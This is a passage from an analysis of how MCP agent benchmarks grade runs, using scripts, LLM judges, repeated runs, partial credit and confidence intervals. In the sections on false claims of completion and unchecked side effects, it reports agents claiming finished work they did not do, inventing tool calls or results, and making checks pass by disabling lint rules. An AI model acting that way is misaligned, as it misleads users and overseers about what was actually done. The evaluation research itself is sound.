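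These checks are also unlikely to reveal scripts that are too lenient, because a task that several models pass looks normal, unlike one that every model fails. Someone has to inspect successful runs as well to find out whether the models actually completed the task.

### Correct work that fails and damage that passes

Longer instructions reduce the number of correct results that a script fails. MCPMark's instructions seem to be long partly because they specify names, places and formats that a user might leave to the agent. In the résumé task, the script could fairly fail an agent that put the skills section at the top of the page, because the instructions say where the section belongs. But the task then tests whether an agent follows a specification more than whether it makes sensible choices.

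Most failures in MCPMark's results are what Wu and colleagues call implicit, meaning that the run ends normally but the script finds that the result does not meet the requirements. Implicit failures make up 84% of failures for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and 52% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wu and colleagues attribute them to problems such as poor reasoning and planning. That is probably true of most, but the category would also include any correct runs that a script wrongly rejected, and the percentages don't show how many of those there are.

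Unchecked side effects cause the opposite error, where a script passes a run that should fail. MCPMark starts its PostgreSQL server in unrestricted mode, which allows an agent to change any table in the database. An agent could build the project-tracking system correctly but accidentally overwrite everyone's salary. The run would pass unless the script also compared the salary table with the original. The reset afterwards would repair the database, so nobody would have a reason to notice the damage.

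For the Leeds request, the script could catch this kind of mistake by comparing every other note:

```python
def others(notes):
    return {k: v for k, v in notes.items() if k != "n-417"}

side_effects = others(before) != others(after)
```

This detects any edited, deleted or newly created note. Doing the same for a large GitHub repository would be harder, because correct work can change many files. In the ESLint task, GPT-5's successful run fixed errors in the existing code so that the new check would pass. Another agent might make the check pass by turning off the rules that the code breaks. A script that tested only whether the check passed would accept both solutions.

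Sometimes a script also doesn't check part of the request. Several of MCP-Universe's browser tasks end with a reminder to close the browser, but a check on the price of a flight would pass whether or not the agent closed it. This gap hardly matters for a browser window. It would matter if the unchecked instruction were to log out of a bank account.

Some requirements are difficult to put into code. In another navigation task, a father wants four "thoughtfully chosen family-friendly stops" between Disneyland and Yosemite. A script can check the rest of the request, which requires each stop to be a restaurant, hotel or petrol station at a particular point along the route, with a rating of at least 4.2. Four petrol stations could therefore pass. A person would probably prefer somewhere the children could eat, but the script can't account for that preference unless someone turns it into a rule.

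In another task, a beginner who finds investment jargon overwhelming asks for three companies whose profits have risen for two quarters in a row. A script can check the companies against their accounts, but it can't easily check whether the agent's explanation would help a beginner. An LLM judge could at least read the explanation, but Luo and colleagues accept the extra work and limitations of scripts because they don't trust LLM judges on current facts.

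### Corrections after release

Even carefully tested tasks can need corrections once other people use them. OSWorld is a well-known desktop benchmark that grades with scripts. After its release, XLANG, the research group behind it, fixed more than 300 issues for a revised edition called OSWorld-Verified, including changes to websites, ambiguous instructions and unreliable evaluation. OSWorld has fewer than 400 tasks, although one task can have several issues. It uses different software from the MCP suites, so its issue count doesn't indicate how many faults MCPMark or MCP-Universe contains.

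Such faults matter more as models improve. If faulty scripts reject every run on 5% of a suite's tasks, they account for about a tenth of the failures of a model with a success rate of 52.56%, like GPT-5 on MCPMark, and half the failures of one that passes 90%. No model could score above 95%, and differences between the best models would depend increasingly on small details of the remaining scripts.

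Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, now reports results on a corrected edition called MCPMark-Verified. LLM Reference's *MCP Mark Verified*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists a score that Moonshot reported in 2026 for Kimi K2.7-Code, but not the harness or evaluator that produced it. The edition's name suggests a revision like OSWorld's, but does not show which instructions or scripts changed.

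Those details affect what a higher score means. Correcting a script that rejects valid work makes a benchmark more accurate, while removing a difficult requirement makes it easier. Wu and colleagues deliberately made a separate set of 50 MCPMark tasks easier, ten per service, by relaxing some requirements or adding hints. To compare scores on MCPMark and MCPMark-Verified, readers would need a list of the changes, or results for the same model and harness on both editions. Otherwise they could mistake a change in the grading for an improvement in the models.

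## Grading with a language model as judge

The script for the Leeds request would fail an agent that wrote "wet" instead of "rain", but a language model can recognise that both give the same forecast. LiveMCPBench, MCP-Bench and MCP-Atlas therefore use an LLM judge, but the judge gets different evidence and answers a different question in each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Default judge | What the judge receives | What it returns | Judge calls per run |
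|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMCPBench | DeepSeek-V3 | Request, key points, final answer, tool calls and results, tool descriptions | Success or failure | 1 |
| MCP-Bench | o4-mini | Two versions of the request, final answer, summary of the run, list of tools, notes on how the tools depend on one another | Six scores from 1 to 10 | 5 |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | One claim and the final answer | Fulfilled, partially fulfilled or not fulfilled | 4.7 on average |

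### One verdict on the whole run

LiveMCPBench's key points for the Leeds request might be to get Saturday's forecast for Leeds, find the note about Amina, and add the forecast to it. The judge compares these points with the agent's tool calls and final answer, writes its reasoning, and then gives a verdict of "success" or "failure". Mo and colleagues also instruct it to fail any agent that takes information from memory instead of a tool, even if the information is correct.

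Each key point the students wrote had to describe one tool action that someone could confirm from the logs. This makes the points easy to check, but it can tie the grade to one way of doing the task. One task asks for a PDF report, including a word cloud, on trends in WeChat Reading, a Chinese reading app. Three of the five human-written key points are to create a Word document, write in it, and convert it to PDF. An agent that produced the PDF directly would satisfy the user but skip all three, so the judge would have to recognise that those steps were optional.

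DeepSeek-V3 was also told to write key points for this task, listing only what is in the request. Its points cover the PDF, the title, the folder, the summary of trends and the word cloud. Mo and colleagues describe the two lists as similar apart from their order, but only DeepSeek-V3's list leaves the agent free to choose how to do the task. This may explain why most of the judges they tested agreed with people more often when they used key points written by a model. DeepSeek-V3 itself made the best use of the key points written by people.

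The judge does not inspect the files or notes that the agent leaves behind. Mo and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that the tool calls and descriptions are enough to tell whether a task succeeded. If `append_to_note` reported success but saved nothing, this judge would probably pass the run, while a script that read the note would fail it.

### Six scores from a rubric

Wang and colleagues ask the judge in MCP-Bench to score six aspects of each run:

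- **Task fulfilment:** how many of the requirements the agent met
- **Grounding:** how many statements in the answer have support in the tool results
- **Tool appropriateness:** how well the tools suited each subtask
- **Parameter accuracy:** whether the arguments were correct and complete
- **Dependency awareness:** whether the agent used the output of one tool correctly in the next
- **Parallelism and efficiency:** whether it avoided redundant calls and made independent calls together

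The last item covers something LiveMCPBench's judge would ignore. In the Leeds example, the agent got the forecast before it searched for the note. Neither call depended on the other's result, so the agent could have made both at once, and MCP-Bench's judge could deduct marks for the delay.

The rubric ties scores to percentages, so an agent that meets 16 of 20 requirements should get 8 for task fulfilment. But Wang and colleagues also tell the judge to count only perfect work. If the agent completes part of a task correctly but makes one redundant call, that part counts as 0% perfect. The judge should start from 4 or 5 and treat 8 or above as exceptional.

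Low scores therefore partly reflect strict marking. None of the 20 models averages more than 0.36 out of 1 for parallelism and efficiency, and it is hard to tell how much poor planning contributes to the low scores.

Some of the instructions also conflict. The judge should ignore verbosity, but work must be concise to count as perfect. Work with a 20% defect rate gets a 7 in one example and an 8 in others. Two judges could both follow the instructions and still resolve these conflicts differently.

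### Testing the rubric's stability

An LLM judge's scores can change with the order of the items in a rubric. To reduce this effect, Wang and colleagues shuffle the order five times, submit each version separately and average the scores.

They tested the method on 50 new tasks that used a web-search server and a time server. Three models (o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) acted as judges. For each task, the researchers calculated the coefficient of variation of the three scores for task completion:

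CV = *σ* / *μ* × 100%

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores and *μ* is their mean. Scores of 5, 6 and 7, for example, have a mean of 6, a standard deviation of 0.82 and a CV of 13.6%. Three people also rated their agreement with the judges' scores as 0 (disagree), 1 (partly agree) or 2 (fully agree).

| Method | Average CV between judges | Average human agreement, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
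| No shuffling or averaging | 16.8% | 1.24 |
| Five shuffled passes, averaged | 15.1% | 1.43 |

Shuffling and averaging helped, but only a little. Averaging five independent passes should remove four-fifths of the variance that comes from random differences between passes. If the CVs behave roughly like standard deviations, the random part was only about a quarter of the original variance:

- original variance: 16.8² ≈ 282
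- variance after averaging: 15.1² ≈ 228
- random part: (282 − 228) / 0.8 ≈ 68

The other three-quarters comes from lasting differences between the judges. Even an unlimited number of passes would reduce the CV only to about 14.6%, so the choice of judge matters more than the order of the rubric.

The human ratings are also a fairly easy test of the judge, because the annotators saw each score before deciding whether they agreed with it, and several different scores may have seemed reasonable. Asking people to score the runs independently would have been a stricter test.

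The ablation does not test another possible bias, that the judge favours models from its own company. The judge, o4-mini, is made by OpenAI, whose models take the first three places in MCP-Bench. GPT-5 also leads MCP-Universe and MCPMark, which grade with scripts, so judge bias is not needed to explain its first place. GPT-OSS-120B's third place is more surprising, because it narrowly beats Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 here but came last in MCP-Universe. Differences in tasks and harnesses could explain this, as could bias in the judge.

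### Checking the answer claim by claim

In MCP-Atlas, each task has a list of claims that a correct answer should contain. The judge compares one claim at a time with the agent's final answer. A fulfilled claim scores 1, a partially fulfilled claim 0.5 and an unfulfilled claim 0. The run passes if the mean score is at least 0.75.

In one example from *MCP-Atlas*, the user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman about controls on online advertising. The user also wants the date and locality of their own company's advertising campaign with the highest engagement rate. There are five claims:

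1. the title of the paper
2. its abstract
3. the fact that three campaigns tie for first place, with an engagement rate of 15%
4. the three starting dates
5. the three localities

An agent that overlooked the tie and reported only one campaign might score 1, 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 0.6, so the run fails, which seems fair.

A second agent might give the abstract and all three dates and localities but omit the paper's title and the engagement rate, because the user did not ask for them. The agent passes with 0.8 if the judge gives half credit for the first and third claims, but fails with 0.6 if the judge gives no credit for them.

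The threshold also lets some wrong answers pass, because an agent can get one of five claims completely wrong and still score 0.8. All claims have the same weight, so the wrong one could be the fact the user most needed. The judge accepts most numbers within 5% of the right value, which is sensible for a market estimate but too loose for an exact count.

The judge receives the agent's final answer but not its tool calls, so the agent can take any route to the answer, but the grade cannot show whether it looked the answer up or remembered it. This method also suits questions much better than edits. In the Leeds example, an agent could say that it had updated the note without doing so, and the judge could not detect this from the final answer.

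*MCP-Atlas* compares three judges on all 1,000 tasks and 20 models. The mean pass rate is 65.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 63.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 62.3% with GPT-5.4. For individual models, the gap between the highest and lowest of the three pass rates ranges from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points.

Most models keep roughly the same rank whichever model is the judge, but Claude Opus 4.7 comes second when Gemini judges, third when GPT-5.4 does and fifth when Claude Opus 4.6 does. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore does not seem to favour its successor. The leading models are so close that the choice of judge can change their order. This test measures how well the judges agree, and all three could share the same mistakes.

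### Agreement with people

Mo and colleagues compared their judge with people by having annotators grade the runs of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. They report two main agreement rates for DeepSeek-V3. The 81.05% covers only Sonnet 4's 95 runs, while the 78.95% appears to cover all 190 runs by both models. (By coincidence, 78.95% is also Sonnet 4's success rate.)

These rates are hard to interpret without a baseline. Claude succeeded on most tasks, so a judge that always answered "success" would also agree with people most of the time. Readers can calculate how often from the published results.

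On Sonnet 4's runs, DeepSeek-V3 and the annotators disagreed 18 times. Mo and colleagues also report an F1 score of 87.32%. If *a* is the number of runs that both passed, then

F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + 18) = 0.8732

which gives *a* = 62. DeepSeek-V3 passed 75 of Sonnet 4's runs in the main results. If the annotators graded the same runs, 13 of those passes were mistakes. The other five disagreements must be runs that people passed and the judge failed, so people passed 67 runs in total. A judge that always answered "success" would therefore agree with them on 67 of the 95 runs.

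| Judge | Runs | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Sonnet 4 | 81.05% (77 of 95) |
| Majority vote of ten models | Sonnet 4 | 77.89% (74 of 95) |
| Always "success" | Sonnet 4 | 70.53% (67 of 95) |
| DeepSeek-R1, the weakest judge | Sonnet 4 | 58.95% (56 of 95) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 78.95% (150 of 190) |
| Always "success" | Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 68.42% (130 of 190) |

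DeepSeek-V3 beats the baseline by about ten percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 does worse than a judge that never looks at the run.

The majority vote agreed with people on three fewer runs than DeepSeek-V3 alone, but on many more than DeepSeek-R1. Mo and colleagues recommend voting when nobody knows which judge is most reliable. They also report that on 97.89% of the runs, at least one of the ten judges agreed with people. Voting can't be expected to reach that figure, because it would require knowing which judge to trust on each run.

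The same calculation for Opus 4 gives a full breakdown of the 190 runs:

| | Judge: success | Judge: failure |
|---|---|---|
| People: success | 116 | 14 |
| People: failure | 26 | 34 |

The judge passed 89% of the successful runs but also 43% of the failed ones. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement.

These mistakes inflated the two Claude models' scores. By the annotators' grades, Sonnet 4's success rate would be 70.5% instead of 78.95%, and Opus 4's would be 66.3% instead of 70.5%. The gap between the two models would shrink from eight tasks to four.

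### False claims of completion

Mo and colleagues sorted the judge's disagreements with people into four types. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of runs, out of 40:

- 18 (45%) in which the agent wrongly assumed that it had finished, or that it had information it lacked, and the judge accepted this
- 12 (30%) in which the judge and annotators disagreed about whether an answer was complete
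- 7 (17.5%) in which they differed over details such as formatting or a missing justification
- 3 (7.5%) of other kinds, mostly mistakes by the annotators

The 18 false claims of completion make up most of the judge's 26 wrong passes. In one case, the agent had to find information and save it in a file. It created the file without getting the right information, and the judge passed the run because the file existed. Mo and colleagues suggest the judge tends to miss important details in long, complicated trajectories.

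They also studied the narrower problem of agents inventing tool calls or results. About 9% of Sonnet 4's 814 tool calls involved such hallucinations. Among the Claude runs, they found 11 cases where a hallucination could have misled the judge. The judge caught eight and missed three, or 1.6% of the 190 runs. This suggests that invented calls rarely mislead the judge, but it doesn't cover agents that make only real calls, fail to get what they need, and still claim to have finished.

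Mo and colleagues propose having the judge check each requirement separately and find evidence for it in the raw tool results. In the example above, the judge would look for the result that supplied the information and find none. This would combine MCP-Atlas's narrow questions with the evidence that LiveMCPBench gives its judge, though it would probably require more calls to the judge.

### Why rankings hold when scores change

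To find out how much their results depended on DeepSeek-V3, Mo and colleagues regraded the runs of all 12 models with Qwen2.5-72B. These are eight of the results:

| Model | DeepSeek-V3 as judge | Qwen2.5-72B as judge | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.95% | 77.89% | −1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 70.53% | 64.21% | −6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 52.63% | 51.58% | −1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 44.21% | 31.58% | −12.6 |
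| Qwen2.5-72B | 43.16% | 38.95% | −4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.11% | 31.58% | −10.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.95% | 27.37% | −11.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.53% | 25.26% | −5.3 |

All 12 models scored lower with the new judge, by 7.3 percentage points on average, but their order barely changed. Kendall's tau-b, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match, was 0.88. Of the 66 pairs of models, 60 stayed in the same order, three swapped places, and three were tied under one of the judges.

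Two of the models tested also served as judges. Qwen2.5-72B rose from eighth place to sixth when it graded itself, while DeepSeek-V3's score fell by 10.5 percentage points when it no longer graded itself. Each may slightly favour its own runs, but the evidence is weak because other models with similar scores changed by similar amounts.

To see why the order can stay the same while the scores change, suppose that a model truly succeeds on a share *p* of its tasks. The judge's sensitivity is the share of successful runs that it passes, and its false-pass rate is the share of failed runs that it passes. Then

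observed pass rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × false-pass rate

Suppose that judges A and B both have a sensitivity of 90%, but A passes 20% of failed runs and B only 5%:

| True success rate | Pass rate with judge A | Pass rate with judge B | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 69.0% | 64.5% | 4.5 |
| 40% | 48.0% | 39.0% | 9.0 |
| 20% | 34.0% | 22.0% | 12.0 |

Both judges rank the models correctly. Any judge does this on average if it passes successful runs more often than failed ones and treats all models alike. But the scores depend heavily on the false-pass rate, especially for weak models, which have more failed runs that the judge can pass by mistake. LiveMCPBench's results partly fit this pattern, since the scores of Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 changed little and GPT-4.1's score changed a lot.

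The ranking can be wrong if one model's failures are more convincing than another's, so that the judge passes a higher share of them. Suppose the judge still passes 90% of true successes. A model that succeeds on 50% of tasks and has 5% of its failures passed would score 47.5%. A model that succeeds on 45% of tasks and has 30% of its failures passed would score 57%.

As a judge, DeepSeek-V3 almost certainly treats models differently. It passed 43% of Claude's failed runs. If it passed every model's failed runs at that rate, even a model that failed every task would have scored about 43%, but five of the 12 models scored lower. The 43% comes from only 60 failed runs, so the true rate could plausibly be between 32% and 56%, but Qwen3-32B scored 30.53%, below even that range.

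Claude's failures may be harder to spot because its runs are longer than most. Whatever the reason, checking only Claude's runs cannot show how accurately the judge grades the other models, so annotators would need to grade a sample of each model's runs.

### Current facts and writing style

Luo and colleagues chose scripts to grade MCP-Universe partly because an LLM judge's knowledge is static. For example, a model trained last year cannot identify the cheapest flight to Beijing next Tuesday. They also argue that LLM judges have a style bias, so the way an answer is written can affect its grade.

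The first objection is less serious if the judge can read the tool results. LiveMCPBench's judge doesn't need the price of a flight in advance, because it can compare the agent's answer with what the travel server returned. But this evidence comes from the agent's own searches. If the agent searched for the wrong date, the price in its answer would still match the result, and the judge would have to detect the mistake in the search arguments. MCP-Universe's dynamic evaluators avoid this problem because they look up the answer independently.

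MCP-Atlas's judge sees no tool results, so the benchmark requires tasks to use facts that will stay the same throughout the evaluation period. The judge checks the agent's answer against stored claims, much as a script would check it against stored answers, but because the judge is a language model, it can accept different wording.

*MCP-Atlas* also criticises LiveMCPBench and MCP-Bench because their judges may score a long answer differently from a short, correct one. Wang and colleagues tell their judge to ignore fluency, formatting and verbosity, but their ablation does not test whether the judge complies. Asking about one claim at a time, as *MCP-Atlas* does, should reduce the effect of style. The three judges in MCP-Atlas differ by at most 3.1 percentage points in their mean pass rates, compared with 7.3 for the two judges in LiveMCPBench. But MCP-Atlas also uses newer judges, so the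 narrower questions may not be the main reason for the smaller difference.

Mo and colleagues' main argument for an LLM judge is that many tasks have several valid solutions. An agent could find the day's news with any of several search engines, and fixed rules could not easily cover every combination of tools. This is a good argument against graders that require particular calls, but a much weaker one against MCPMark's scripts, which also accept any sequence of tool calls. An LLM judge's real advantage is that it can assess content whose right answer nobody can write down in advance, such as a summary of today's news.

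### Choosing a grader

The best grader depends mainly on what the agent has to produce:

| Task | Most suitable grader | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Change a database, repository or page | Script that checks the final state | The script may miss unwanted changes elsewhere |
| Report a price or count that keeps changing | Script that looks up the current value | The value may change before the check |
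| Answer a question about settled facts | LLM judge with a list of claims | The list may include facts the user did not ask for |
| Summarise news or recommend a product | LLM judge that reads the tool results | The judge may accept a false claim of completion |

An LLM judge adds little when grading the first kind of task and can introduce errors. A script can check only superficial features of responses to the last kind, such as the length of a summary or whether it mentions a certain name.

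Many tasks have parts that suit different graders. In the WeChat Reading task, a script could check that the PDF exists in the right folder, then extract its text and pass it to an LLM judge along with the raw tool results. The judge would only have to assess whether the report summarises the trends in those results. It would no longer have to rely on the agent's claim that the report exists, or infer its contents from a long list of tool calls.

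## What a score measures: repeated runs, partial credit and sampling error

Scripts and LLM judges grade one run at a time. Researchers combine hundreds of these grades into a score, which depends on how often they repeat each task and whether they give credit for unfinished work. A benchmark with fewer tasks can detect only larger differences between models.

### Four runs of the same task

Wu and colleagues ran MCPMark's 127 tasks four times each and report three measures:

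- **pass@1:** the share of tasks passed in a single run, averaged over the four runs
- **pass@4:** the share of tasks passed in at least one of the four runs
- **pass^4:** the share of tasks passed in all four runs

GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort passed 267 of 508 runs, a pass@1 of 52.56%. It passed 87 of the 127 tasks in at least one of four runs (a pass@4 of 68.50%) and 43 tasks in all four (a pass^4 of 33.86%).

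Suppose that GPT-5 had the same chance of success, *p* = 0.5256, on every run of every task. Then

pass^4 = *p*⁴ ≈ 7.6%

pass@4 = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ ≈ 94.9%

At the other extreme, if GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, all three measures would be 52.56%. The real results are between these extremes, so GPT-5's chance of success must vary a lot from task to task. The published percentages for each service can be converted into numbers of tasks:

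| Service | Tasks | Passed in all four runs | Passed in one to three | Never passed | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 21 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 76.19% |
| Filesystem | 30 | 11 | 12 | 7 | 57.50% |
| GitHub | 23 | 4 | 11 | 8 | 47.83% |
| Playwright | 25 | 9 | 5 | 11 | 43.00% |
| Notion | 28 | 9 | 5 | 14 | 41.96% |
| All | 127 | 43 | 44 | 40 | 52.56% |
| All, if every task were equally hard | 127 | 10 | 111 | 6 | 52.56% |

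GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks in all four runs and failed about a third in all four. Four runs are too few to show that it will always pass the first group, since it has a 66% chance of passing a task four times in a row even if it passes that task only 90% of the time. But most of these 83 tasks must be either easy or very hard for GPT-5.

The table also shows that a higher pass@1 doesn't always mean more consistent results. GPT-5 does better on GitHub than on Notion in a single run, but it passes only 4 of 23 GitHub tasks in every run, compared with 9 of 28 on Notion. GPT-5 usually gets the same result each time it attempts a Notion task, but it often passes a GitHub task in one run and fails it in another.

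The three measures can also rank models differently. GPT-5 mini beats Kimi K2 on pass@1 (27.36% to 21.85%) and pass@4 (45.67% to 31.50%), but Kimi K2 passes 16 tasks in all four runs and GPT-5 mini only 12. (A difference of four tasks could easily be luck.)

Wu and colleagues argue that pass^4 reflects real conditions better than the other two. That seems right for a job an agent repeats unattended, such as updating the same report every night. For someone who gives an agent a different job each time, pass@1 is more relevant. If that person picked four MCPMark tasks at random, GPT-5 would complete all four only about 7.6% of the time, because the four would probably include at least one hard task.

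Pass@4 suits a user who can check the result and try again, but it understates the work that trying again can involve. MCPMark's harness restores the initial state after every run, and its script identifies the successful attempt. In ordinary use, a failed first attempt at the Leeds request might leave a wrong forecast in Amina's note. The user would have to notice the mistake and remove it before the second attempt.

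### Credit for part of a task

In the résumé task, an agent that replaced the old project correctly but left out two of the three skills got the same grade as one that did nothing. This all-or-nothing scoring is standard in MCPMark and MCP-Universe, but Luo and colleagues also report the average share of each task's checks that a model passes:

| Model | Tasks completed | Average share of checks passed | Average share on failed tasks |
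|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.72% | 60.23% | 29% |
| Grok-4 | 33.33% | 49.01% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.44% | 50.61% | 30% |
| o3 | 26.41% | 38.95% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.18% | 41.32% | 28% |

The last column follows from the other two, because a completed task has passed all its checks. GPT-5, for example, gets 43.72 points of its 60.23% from completed tasks. The remaining 16.51 points come from the 56.28% of tasks it failed, so its average score on those tasks is about 29% (16.51 / 56.28).

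Claude Sonnet 4 passes a slightly larger share of checks than Grok-4 but completes nine fewer tasks. Its failed runs pass more of their checks on average, but all-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for this. GPT-4.1 also passes a larger share of checks than o3, but the gap in completed tasks is wider, with 42 for GPT-4.1 and 61 for o3.

Some of this partial credit is worth little to a user, because some checks are for format, and a wrong answer in the right format can earn credit. GPT-4.1 passes the format checks much more often than o3.

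Completing a task with several checks is also harder than passing any one of them. If a task had three checks and a model passed each one independently 60% of the time, it would complete the task only 22% of the time. GPT-5 passes a similar share of checks but completes a much larger share of tasks, so its passes must be concentrated in certain tasks. The same pattern appears in the repeated runs on MCPMark.

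Whether partial credit makes sense depends on the task. A holiday plan with one missing opening time is still useful, but an agent that looks up a forecast and never saves it to the note hasn't done what the user asked. Partial credit can also show progress in weak models that complete almost no tasks.

MCP-Atlas takes a middle course, with partial credit for claims but a pass mark of 0.75 for each task. *MCP-Atlas* also gives the results for two other pass marks:

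| Model | Mean claim score | Pass mark 0.50 | Pass mark 0.75 | Pass mark 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 0.862 | 89.6% | 82.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.839 | 90.6% | 78.2% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.821 | 90.2% | 75.3% | 56.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.517 | 55.8% | 40.2% | 27.1% |

The ranking of all 20 models changes little between pass marks of 0.50 and 0.75 (rank correlation 0.965), but the scores and the gaps between the top models change a great deal. GPT-5.5 is level with Muse Spark at the lowest pass mark and 15 percentage points behind at the highest. Its answers usually cover most of the claims, but they miss something more often than Muse Spark's do.

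### MCP-Bench's overall score

MCP-Bench has no pass mark at all. Wang and colleagues report an overall score between 0 and 1, which combines the judge's six scores with three rates that code calculates from the tool calls:

- the share of calls that name a tool the agent has
- the share of calls to real tools whose arguments fit the schema
- the share of calls that return a result without a runtime error

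Each model's overall score appears to be the mean of four numbers: the average of the three rates, and the averages of the judge's two scores for completion, two for tool use and two for planning. This formula is inferred from the published figures, but it reproduces the overall scores of all 20 models to within 0.001, and a different one would be unlikely to fit so well.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5 |
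|---|---|---|
| Valid calls | 0.921 | 0.995 |
| Completion | 0.278 | 0.753 |
| Tool use | 0.331 | 0.758 |
| Planning | 0.181 | 0.494 |
| Mean of the four | 0.428 | 0.750 |
| Published overall score | 0.428 | 0.749 |

Llama 3.1 8B gets 0.230 of its 0.428 score (54%) from valid calls. A call counts as valid if it runs, whether or not it helps. In the Leeds example, a request for the weather in Leeds, Alabama, would earn full marks on all three rates.

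All 20 models average at least 0.918 on valid calls, which adds between 0.23 and 0.25 to every overall score. This hardly separates the models, but it makes weak ones look closer to strong ones. GPT-5's overall score is 1.75 times Llama 3.1 8B's. If the overall score left out valid calls, the two models would score 0.668 and 0.263, a ratio of about 2.5.

The equal weights also make planning count as much as completion. GLM-4.5 has a higher completion score than Qwen3-235B (0.604 to 0.587), but Qwen3-235B ranks above it overall because it scores better on planning and tool use. A user who cares mainly about the answer might prefer GLM-4.5.

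GPT-5's score of 0.749 therefore doesn't mean that it completed 75% of the tasks. Its task fulfilment score of 0.677 comes closest to measuring completed work, but that is an average, not a success rate. GPT-5 could have earned it by meeting about two-thirds of the requirements in every task, or by doing most tasks almost perfectly and failing the rest. The judge's strict marking makes the score even harder to convert into a share of tasks completed.

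### How much of a score is luck

Wu and colleagues report a pass@1 of 52.56% ± 1.29 for GPT-5. The 1.29 is the standard deviation of the success rates in the four runs, so it measures how much the score changes when GPT-5 attempts the same 127 tasks again. It does not measure how much the score would change if the experts had written 127 other tasks of the same kind. Claude Opus 4.1 has ± 0.00, apparently because it ran only once.

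The standard error estimates this second kind of variation. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks with one run each, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 127, the formula gives a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true success rate from about 41% to 59%. The formula treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones. It doesn't correct for a biased choice of tasks, such as leaving out those that models already solve.

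Running the same tasks more times reduces the standard error only a little. GPT-5's four-run average has a standard error of about 3.7 points, estimated from how many tasks it passed in all, some or none of the runs. Even unlimited runs would reduce this only to about 3.4, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite. Researchers would need four times as many tasks to halve the standard error.

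Comparing two models adds a complication, since both attempt the same tasks. Only the tasks on which they disagree affect the gap between them. If two models that each score 50% had nothing in common, they would disagree on half the tasks. Real models tend to find the same tasks easy, so they probably disagree on fewer. The last two columns show how large a gap has to be before chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time:

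| Suite | Tasks | Standard error of a 50% score | Gap needed if models disagree on half the tasks | Gap needed if they disagree on a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 5.1 points | 14.2 points | 10.1 points |
| MCPMark | 127 | 4.4 points | 12.3 points | 8.7 points |
| MCP-Universe | 231 | 3.3 points | 9.1 points | 6.4 points |
| MCP-Atlas | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 4.4 points | 3.1 points |

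GPT-5 leads Grok-4 by 20.9 points in MCPMark and 10.4 in MCP-Universe, so its lead passes this test in both suites. Many smaller gaps fail it. In MCPMark, the models in second to sixth place score 31.69%, 29.92%, 28.15%, 27.36% and 25.39%, with less than two points between neighbours. GPT-5 scores 52.56% at medium effort and 51.57% at high effort, a gap too small to show that the higher setting made it worse. In LiveMCPBench, Claude Sonnet 4 beats Claude Opus 4 by eight tasks out of 95, which would pass the test only if the two models' results differed on at most 12 tasks.

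The results by domain in MCP-Universe leave the ranking of Grok-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 uncertain. Grok-4 completes 77 tasks and Claude 68, a gap of 3.9 points. Grok-4 is ahead by three tasks in navigation, one in browser automation and 11 in web searching, while Claude is ahead by six in financial analysis. There are therefore at least 21 tasks that one model completes and the other fails. If there are no others, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 6 would arise by chance about 8% of the time. If there are more, the evidence for Grok-4's lead is weaker. The models' change of order under partial credit therefore deserves little attention.

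Scores for single domains are much less precise. The standard error of a 50% score is about 9 points on MCPMark's 30 file tasks and 11 on MCP-Universe's 19 tasks in 3D design. GPT-5 scored 52.63% on those 19 tasks by completing ten of them.

MCP-Bench gives partial credit on tasks, so the standard error has to be calculated from how much scores vary between tasks. It is usually smaller than for all-or-nothing grades. Even so, with 104 tasks, the gap between GPT-OSS-120B at 0.692 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.690 is almost certainly too small to show that either model is better.

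### The case for a thousand tasks

*MCP-Atlas* argues that suites such as MCP-Universe and MCPMark are too small for statistically robust comparisons across the variety of work that agents do. According to the paper, these suites have fewer than 250 tasks because writing tasks and verification scripts by hand takes so much work. MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks and uses lists of claims instead of verification scripts.

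The paper estimates sampling error with a bootstrap. A program draws 1,000 tasks at random from a model's results, with some tasks appearing more than once and others not at all, and calculates the pass rate. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the pass rates form the confidence interval. For a model that scores 78.2%, the interval is ± 2.5 points.

Even without scripts, this precision took about 4,600 hours of expert work, an average of 4.6 hours per task. That is at least seven times the total for MCPMark. The case for a larger suite is strong if the aim is to rank models with similar scores or compare them within a domain. It is weaker for showing that GPT-5 was well ahead of its rivals in 2025, since MCPMark's 127 tasks were enough for that.

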